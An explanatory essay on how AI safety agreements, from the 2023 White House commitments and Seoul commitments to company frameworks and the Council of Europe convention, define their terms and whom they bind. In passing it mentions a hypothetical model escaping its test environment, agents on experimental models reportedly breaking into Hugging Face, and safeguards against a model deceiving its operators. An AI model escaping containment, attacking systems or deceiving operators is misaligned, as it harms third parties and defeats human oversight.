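# How AI safety agreements define their terms and which developers they bind

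## What an AI safety agreement has to settle

An AI safety agreement is a text in which governments, AI companies or both promise to do or refrain from certain things so that advanced AI does not cause serious harm. A few are treaties, but most are less formal, such as joint statements, memoranda or lists of pledges on a company's website. Nearly all concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, but each agreement defines those models differently.

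The scope of an AI safety agreement can depend on a single phrase. In an early American example from July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House eight commitments, including a promise to test their models for a list of risks. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July commitments covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave examples but no way to measure overall power. A company about to release a model that was better than its rivals at programming but worse at biology could conclude that the promise applied, or that it didn't, and nothing in the wording would prove it wrong. A model that only matched the most powerful existing one would seem to fall outside the wording, although it might be just as dangerous.

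### Four questions

The phrase about the frontier is an attempt, and not a very good one, to answer one of four questions that every such agreement faces:

1. Who is a party?
2. Which models or events trigger the duty?
3. What act does the party owe?
4. Who decides whether the party has done it?

It was clear which companies were parties to the 2023 commitments. Seven joined in July, and the total later reached 15. Those companies are signatories. A developer that an agreement does not bind is an outsider, whether it was not invited, declined to join, or falls outside the agreement's definitions.

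The text specified some of the promised actions more clearly than others. In a commentary from the same month, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye noted that some promises were concrete enough to act on at once, such as testing for the listed risks and reporting a system's capabilities and limitations to users. Others used words like "developing" and "prioritizing", which leave a company plenty of discretion. The commitments also did not appoint anyone to decide whether a company had kept them. Researchers eventually began assessing this themselves, in papers such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

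### Instruments and whom they bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's name therefore does little to determine whether it is a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one.

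A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and it binds a developer only through domestic law. Suppose a state promises by treaty that developers on its territory will test their models. The developers have no duty under the treaty to do so until the state passes a statute, applies an existing one, or (if its constitution allows) lets its courts apply the treaty directly. If the state does none of these, only the state is in breach, because it has not kept its promise to the other states.

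Governments often want something less binding than a treaty, so they issue a joint statement of what they intend to do. As long as they did not mean to create legal duties, the statement binds them only politically. Any of them can withdraw with some damage to its reputation, and signing gives none of them new power over developers.

Memoranda of understanding are harder to classify, because the term covers both non-binding arrangements between governments and arrangements between a government agency and a single company. When an agency signs a memorandum with a developer, for example to test a model before release, it applies only to those two parties. Whether a court would enforce it depends on its wording and the applicable contract law.

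A company pledge binds, at most, the company that makes it, and that company can change it later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the 2023 White House commitments, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the internal safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found that companies revise such commitments unilaterally and that competition weakens them, since once one company lowers its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. The paper also credits these companies with building more safety infrastructure than any law required, but because that work is voluntary, they remain free to stop it.

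### How to read a treaty, and why a pledge is different

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out an agreed method for resolving disputes over a treaty's wording. Under Article 31, readers must interpret the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any annexes. Readers must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and of later practice that shows the parties agree on it. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in the standard commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, class these as means of interpretation additional to the context, along with other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, that meaning replaces the ordinary one. Drafting records are only a supplement, used to confirm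 a reading or to settle the meaning when it would otherwise remain obscure or absurd.

In an invented case, two states agree by treaty to warn each other of any serious "AI incident" but leave the term undefined. One of them has a near miss, in which a model escapes its test environment and harms nobody, and its government doesn't report it. An interpreter would start with ordinary usage, which doesn't help much, because in aviation an "incident" includes events that merely could have affected safety, while in everyday speech it often means that something bad has happened. The preamble might show whether the parties wanted to prevent harm or only to stay calm after it. The interpreter would then look at how the states had applied the treaty. If both had reported near misses for three years without complaint, that would probably settle the question. Reports from only one state would carry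 little weight, because the practice has to show that both parties share the reading.

A treaty in two languages can also go wrong if the texts differ in meaning. Article 33 gives each authentic text equal authority, unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and presumes that the terms mean the same in both. If the texts differ in a way that the usual methods of interpretation cannot resolve, the reader has to adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

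Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. So a government that declines to join an AI safety treaty owes nothing under it, and the treaty gives that government no reason to regulate its own developers.

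China has joined the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. This matters less because, as the arbitration firm Aceris Law points out, the rules of interpretation in Articles 31 to 33 count as customary international law. The firm adds that some states that never ratified the Convention have expressly recognised parts of it as custom.

The Convention's rules do not formally govern a voluntary pledge, because they apply to treaties between states and a developer is not a state. A developer's promise to the White House or the public is not an agreement under international law, and the customary version of the rules does not cover it either, since that also applies to treaties. A joint statement that governments did not intend as law is not a treaty, so it also falls outside the rules. People can still borrow the method to interpret a pledge, and it is sensible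 to ask about ordinary meaning and purpose. Relying on later practice is riskier. When one company acts on its own reading of a shared pledge, that is evidence only of how that company reads it, and usually no tribunal has the job of choosing between that reading and a rival's.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

A promise that treaty law does not cover can still be enforceable in court, for example as part of a contract. If a developer promises a safeguard in a contract with a customer or a government agency, and the other side gives something in return, that party can sue if the developer does not provide it, though the general public normally cannot. Common-law courts will not enforce a promise so vague that they cannot tell what would count as breaking it.

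The United States has a broader route through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for competition and consumer protection. Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, directs the FTC to prevent companies from using "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Banks, airlines and a few other businesses are exempt. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC repeated that test in a draft policy statement of July 2026 and stated that AI products are not exempt.

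Kelley Drye argues that the FTC could enforce the 2023 commitments because the test does not require a contract or even a signature. Senior officials of seven companies publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also judges a statement by its "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so careful hedging does not automatically protect a company. The FTC has taken a similar position. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes it as telling companies that sell access to models to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

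This theory probably doesn't reach as far as was hoped in 2023. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests. The AI cases that Sayyed (2026) lists in comments on the draft policy, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, concerned claims about product performance. Sayyed calls the sort of statement at issue an "express, falsifiable claim". A promise to run a certain test before release fits that description well, but much of the language in safety pledges is closer to a promise to "prioritize" research into societal risks, which hardly fits it.

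The FTC's willingness to act against AI companies also varies with the administration. Under President Biden, it ran a sweep against exaggerated claims about AI. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes a later policy of reviewing existing orders and seeking to change or set aside those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency still opened a broad inquiry into AI companies, which covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that, at the start of that month, the FTC had not said whether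 it had found any violation.

State attorneys general have similar powers and have moved faster. In October 2026 eight states, including Iowa and Montana, filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users and parents about the safety of its chatbot (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). California's November suit is more relevant to safety agreements. It follows an attack in July 2026 in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single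 it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the case reaches a judgment on the assurances, the court may have to decide what OpenAI committed itself to by describing its monitoring as "robust".

The law of deception holds companies to the promises they make, so a developer can avoid liability for broken promises by making none. The FTC could still call such a developer's conduct unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers, among other things.

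### Why negotiators leave terms open

People who draft AI safety agreements have respectable reasons for leaving many important words undefined.

Sometimes the parties disagree about what a term should cover. One government may think that an "incident" includes a near miss, while another does not. If both care more about reaching an agreement than resolving this difference, they choose a word that each can interpret in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. It lets the parties sign the agreement, but it postpones the dispute until the first case in which their interpretations conflict.

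Precise terms are also harder to write and agree on. To define adequate testing, someone has to decide which risks to test for, which tests to run, how much effort to put in and what result is good enough. Each decision takes technical staff and time, and might drive away a signatory who would have accepted a vaguer version. If a situation seems unlikely to arise, the parties may reasonably decide that defining precise terms for it isn't worth the effort.

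A threshold is the level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty begins. Because the technology changes, a threshold that is clear on the day of signing can cover the wrong models two years later. This can happen with a fixed amount of training computation, for example, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount. The 2023 wording about the "current industry frontier" avoided this problem by moving with the industry, but it was impossible to measure.

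A less respectable reason for loose wording is that a company may also want credit for a promise without being constrained by it. Kelley Drye remarked that the companies behind the 2023 commitments agreed only to what they wanted to. Readers usually can't tell from the text alone which motive led to a loose word.

### Open, self-defined and delegated terms

Vague words in an agreement differ in who, if anyone, has the authority to decide what they mean. An open term is a word that a duty depends on, but that the text does not define and nobody has the authority to define. Two signatories can therefore act on incompatible readings of it and both claim to comply. Adding a definition does not always solve this, because the definition may depend on another undefined term, as happened with "more powerful" in 2023.

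A self-defined term is one that each signatory defines for itself, as when companies promise not to exceed a level of risk that each of them chooses. This may be the weakest arrangement in substance, because a company can choose a level it expects never to reach. But once the company publishes its choice, others can hold it to a definite standard. A regulator relying on Section 5 could more easily act against a company that broke its own published threshold than against one that fell short of somebody's idea of "appropriate" safeguards. However, a company can avoid breaking its threshold by rewriting the definition first.

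An agreement can delegate a term, leaving a regulator, a standards organisation or a committee of the parties to define it later. This can produce a single definition that keeps up with the technology. Until that body acts, however, nobody knows exactly what the duty requires, and the parties argue instead about who sits on the body and whether it can outvote a reluctant member. If the body never meets or never agrees, the term stays undefined, and each developer will keep applying whichever meaning suits it.

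## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and their company-set thresholds

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement. New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) places no obligation on any developer. The governments affirmed that those who build frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety and encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control harmful capabilities.

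The declaration matters here mainly for its description of the frontier, which the companies adopted six months later with small changes. The governments at Bletchley described the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow AI that could cause harm, which would cover, for example, a system that only designs proteins. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, nearly every large general-purpose model since then is a frontier model, but if it refers to the day the text is read, the standard rises as models improve.

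### What counts as frontier AI

The companies made their commitments at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The definition of frontier AI is close to the one from Bletchley, but it omits the word "today's" and excludes narrow systems. The commitments therefore don't cover a narrow system such as a protein-design tool, even if it is dangerous.

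The Seoul definition covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This closes a gap in the 2023 White House commitments, which left out a model that only equaled the best existing one. The definition leaves unclear whether a model has to match the leaders in all capabilities, in most, or in a single dangerous one. It is also unclear whether "the most advanced models" include those that a developer has built but not released. If they do, a company with a very strong unreleased model could argue that everything it sells falls short of the frontier.

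The definition is also relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model simply because someone builds a better one. Because the commitments refer only to frontier models, a signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders could say that it has nothing to assess. The wording would support that reading, although the company would then find it hard to explain why it signed.

### The eight clauses

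The companies made eight numbered commitments, and they agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

Under Clause I, companies are to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight clauses, and each time the company decides what is appropriate.

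Under Clause II, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and then check whether its models have crossed them. The central term is "intolerable", which each company defines for itself. A company may express its threshold as a model capability, an estimate of risk, a level of safeguards, a context of use, or something else. Two signatories can therefore choose thresholds in different units, and there is no common scale for judging which is stricter.

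The clause limits this freedom somewhat. Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose their thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. Thresholds should also align with international agreements to which the home government is a party. The definitions at the end of the text add what is probably the most useful limit, that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its threshold. A promise only to avoid "unacceptable danger" would not meet this standard.

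The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which reported the end of the Seoul summit, records governments' separate aim of developing shared risk thresholds. These might have narrowed the companies' choice further, but the French summit in February 2025 produced none, and the companies' own thresholds remained the only ones.

In Clauses III and IV, companies commit to describing how they will keep risks within their thresholds, and to continuing to develop and deploy a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds.

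The last promise in Clause IV is the strongest in the text, but it does not require a company to stop whenever a model reaches its threshold. The company sets the threshold, chooses the safeguards and judges whether they work. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. If its newest model reaches that level, the company can train it to refuse such requests, add a filter, estimate that very few dangerous answers will get through, and conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable.

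Clauses II and IV also use the threshold differently. Under clause II, it marks a level of risk before mitigation, while under clause IV, the company compares it with the risk that remains after mitigation. This works if the threshold is an estimate of risk, but it makes little sense if the threshold is a capability, because a filter doesn't change the model's capability. In practice, most companies have treated a capability threshold as the point at which they need stronger safeguards, which is sensible but much weaker than a point at which they stop.

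OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, follows the same pattern. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. This promise mainly covers deployment, whereas the Seoul wording also covers development. Some company policies also contain release clauses. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's.

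A company can still decide to hold a model back. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Those standards were OpenAI's own, so the case is evidence that a self-defined limit sometimes constrains a developer, but it doesn't show whether the Seoul promise played any part.

Clauses V and VI commit companies to keep investing in these processes and to assign people and resources to them, which adds little that anyone could check.

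Clause VII, the public reporting duty, commits companies to be transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the final phrase applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial information, even a small increase in risk justifies withholding information. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require a separate report for each model, which mattered in two of the disputes described below.

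Clause VIII requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and governments take part in its risk assessments, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Rewriting a threshold is therefore consistent with the commitments. Anthropic has kept an unusually full public record of such changes. In October 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable, but the episode also shows that a company that writes its own rule can relax it after missing it.

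### Who signed, and who published a policy

The UK government named 16 original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Two were from South Korea, Samsung Electronics and Naver, and two were from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other three were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. The companies that had gone to the White House in 2023 were all American.

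Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them in an update of 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. On the day of the update, MLex (2025) drew attention to the growing number of Chinese companies on the list. Zhipu had been the only one at first, and 01.AI and MiniMax brought the total to three.

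DeepSeek was not among them, although its R1 model had made it the best-known Chinese developer worldwide only weeks earlier. It is unclear from the list whether anyone had invited it. DeepSeek has not joined the Seoul commitments, so it has never been obliged to set a threshold under them.

Signing was easier than producing the policy. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of what the signatories have published. By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the count stood as follows:

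| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety policy (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no policy (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

A year and a half after promising a policy, ten of the original 16 signatories had a full one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had a full policy. Of the largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the commitments and published a policy.

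The deadline for companies to publish their policies was the French summit. Anthropic had released the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also published theirs before the Seoul meeting, so the commitments mostly described what these three were already doing. Magic and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published in the first days of February 2025, just before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft ready in time and replaced it with a finished policy that August.

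METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies and finds several shared parts, including capability thresholds, protection for model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting deployment. A framework can include these parts and still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management criteria. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also concluded that the commitments were often so vague that no one could tell whether a company had kept them. If so, many of the frameworks fall short of the Seoul text, which calls for thresholds that can be assessed.

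### Five versions of "intolerable"

Biological weapons are the best subject for comparing thresholds, because almost every developer treats them as a severe risk. All five companies below set a limit, but they measure different things.

| Developer | Threshold for biological weapons | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat; a higher tier covers novel threats | Capability, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
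| Anthropic (version 3.3, 2026) | The model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish | Capability, compared with the best human experts |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capability and the harm likely to follow |
| Meta (2025) | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario | The difference that this particular model makes |
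| xAI (2025) | The system answers one in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | How well the safeguards work |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the policies they issued in 2025. All five companies had updated their frameworks by July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The index found the newer documents fuller, but criticised them for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and not making clear who has the authority to decide.

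A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, more help than they could have got from unlimited use of 2021's tools. Because the year is fixed, new models don't raise the baseline. If they did, a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any one model crossing the threshold. OpenAI also has a higher tier for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

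Meta's 2025 policy required it to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level, a firmer response than the other companies promised. But a model reached that level only if it "uniquely" enabled something, meaning that people couldn't do it otherwise. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's might not have counted as unique, so the rival's release could have raised Meta's threshold.

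xAI measured something else entirely. Its figure of one in 20 is about whether the finished system refuses, and the underlying model could be as capable as anyone likes. The Seoul text expressly permits a threshold based on safeguards. It is also the only one of the five that an outsider with the list of questions could verify in an afternoon. The weakness is that the result depends heavily on which questions are on the list, and the one answer in 20 that gets through may be the one that matters.

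Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did set off an alert for cyberattacks that is set below the critical level, after which Google tested the model more often and brought forward some safeguards. Such an alert is one way to follow the instruction in clause II to monitor how close a model is to a breach.

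Anthropic's threshold has changed the most. Before version 3.3 of its policy, the relevant level for novel weapons covered a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the newer test, under which the model must be able to stand in for the world's leading specialists. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but wrote in its version history that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model that greatly speeds up a competent team but could not replace its best scientist seems to meet the old test but not the new one. METR's *Published company policies* already lists a version 3.4 of the policy.

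One difficulty in setting thresholds is that nobody knows exactly where danger begins. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the most useful steps towards a biological weapon, and clause VII allows for them. As a result, the public cannot check the threshold and has to trust the few bodies that can.

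Deciding whether a model has reached a company's written threshold can still require judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model for biologists that refuses fewer questions about sensitive topics. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the model's results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, on which OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of "High" capability, one level below its maximum. The model answered 78.3% correctly, but its score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, on the grounds that a model that declines to answer may well know the answer. OpenAI used this stricter method, found that the model passed the mark on three of four evaluations, and rated it High.

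OpenAI then released the model anyway, to organisations it had approved. This is consistent with the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to deploy a dangerous model with adequate safeguards. But someone who had heard only that companies had promised to respect thresholds for "intolerable" risk might have expected a company to withhold a model that crossed one. OpenAI also treats the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and that did not prevent the release either.

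### Three disputes over meaning

Since 2024, critics have several times accused signatories of breaking their commitments. In three of these cases, the company replied that the critics had misread the commitment, and each reply depended on the meaning of a different word.

The first case concerned the word "frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report on testing and safety that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Critics objected that the model was among OpenAI's best at programming, and that system cards are outsiders' main way to learn what tests the company has run. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, a more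 capable OpenAI model that already had a system card.

This is a fairly good answer under the Seoul definition. A model that trails o3 does not obviously match the most advanced models, unless matching them in one field is enough. Nobody has the authority to decide whether it is. Even if GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model, clause VII does not require a company to publish a card for each model. The critics could point to the opening of the Seoul text, where the companies affirmed that they would publicly report the capabilities and limitations of their frontier models, but whether that covers GPT-4.1 depends on the same definition.

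The practical question is whether a weaker model can add risk. If o3 had been thoroughly tested, a similar but less capable model probably gave malicious users little new. But under clause I, companies should consider the context of deployment as well as capability, and a cheaper model that is easier to build into other products can reach people and uses that the stronger one doesn't. Publishing a short note with the test results would have taken little effort and answered the concern. In May, OpenAI opened a web page where it publishes safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

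The second dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", at first to developers and paying subscribers, and within days to anyone who used the Gemini app. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a longer report at the end of April. Asked about the delay at the time, Google said the launch was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

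In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They argued that a safety report comes too late to warn people if millions can use the model before anyone outside the company can read about its safety tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its model had undergone rigorous checks, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

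The parliamentarians' letter was right to treat the "experimental" model as deployed, but its claim that Google had breached the commitments was weaker. The Seoul text never uses the word "experimental". It refers throughout to deploying a model, and in ordinary usage a company has deployed a product once the general public can use it. If labelling a model experimental changed that, a developer could keep the label on for as long as it liked. But clause I requires companies to assess the risk before deployment, and Google maintained that it had. Clause VII contains the duty to publish and sets no deadline. The parliamentarians had shown that Google reported late by any sensible standard, but they could not point to a standard that the companies had accepted.

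The third dispute concerned OpenAI's own policy. In April 2025 the company issued a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its thresholds. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer operational guidance and stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

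OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so OpenAI said it had complied and would clarify the text. The Midas Project replied that the text was already clear enough. It added that OpenAI had acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which made the exception hard to check.

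This accusation was more serious than the earlier two because the promise had acquired legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated that law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A court would have to decide what the passage meant, and there is less reason than usual to ask the author what an unclear sentence means when that sentence restrains the author. Judges often read ambiguous wording in an ordinary contract against whoever drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a published safety framework the same way.

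OpenAI can also settle the meaning for future cases without a court, by revising its framework. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the Seoul commitments, it may choose either reading, as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

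## The Council of Europe AI convention and its choice on private developers

Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets its own limits and can rewrite them. A treaty can in principle be stricter, because each state that joins owes its duties to the others. The first legally binding international treaty on AI has the title *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. In Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature.

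The treaty aims to keep everything people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to that end, so a state whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. As with other treaties, companies have obligations only once domestic law imposes them.

### What counts as an AI system

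Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, which may affect a physical or virtual environment. The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) traces this wording to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which adopted it in November 2023. The drafters hoped a shared vocabulary would make different countries' rules more compatible. They meant to exclude traditional software that only follows rules written by people. A large language model clearly meets the definition, but so does a program that ranks applicants for social housing.

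Article 3 limits the treaty to activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", but does not define how much potential is enough. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would arguably qualify, since it endangers the right to life, though a government that sees the treaty as being about discrimination and surveillance might disagree. The treaty has no threshold for frontier models, so a model can't fall outside it because a rival builds a better one, which could happen under the Seoul text.

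### The two routes in Article 3

A party must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. According to the explanatory report, these private actors include companies that carry out public tasks under a government contract. If a ministry hired a developer to run a system that decides benefit claims, the whole treaty would apply to that system, though not to the developer's other products.

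For all other private activity, such as training a model to sell, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". The declaration is due when a state signs or ratifies the treaty, and the state can amend it at any time.

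Chapters II to VI contain most of the convention's substance, covering transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 16 most closely resembles the company safety frameworks. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with monitoring and documentation, and "where appropriate" testing before a system is first made available for use. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses are harmful enough to need one.

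The treaty doesn't define "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, a state must do more than acknowledge a risk, but it can use "administrative and voluntary measures" in place of legislation. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty by pointing to non-binding pledges from its companies, perhaps including the Seoul commitments.

The stricter route also leaves plenty of discretion. Its duties also fall on states, many of them apply only "as appropriate", and the explanatory report allows administrative measures throughout. The main advantage of the stricter route is that it lists specific duties, so other governments can check whether a party has any rule on documentation or any way for people to complain. A party on the looser route can be judged only against the treaty's general purpose.

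Whichever route it takes, a party has to report on its measures within two years of joining and set up independent oversight. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have joined, can recommend how to interpret the text, but its recommendations are not binding. Each party therefore largely decides for itself what "appropriate" means, and its declaration may not reveal much about that decision. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any in its declaration, which appears in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

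### Security, defence and research

The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The exclusion for national security is different because it lets each party choose not to apply the treaty to activities that protect its security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The exclusion doesn't depend on who does the work, so it could cover a private laboratory building a system for an intelligence agency. If the laboratory also sold the system to hospitals, the treaty would still cover those sales. It would also cover police work that doesn't involve national security.

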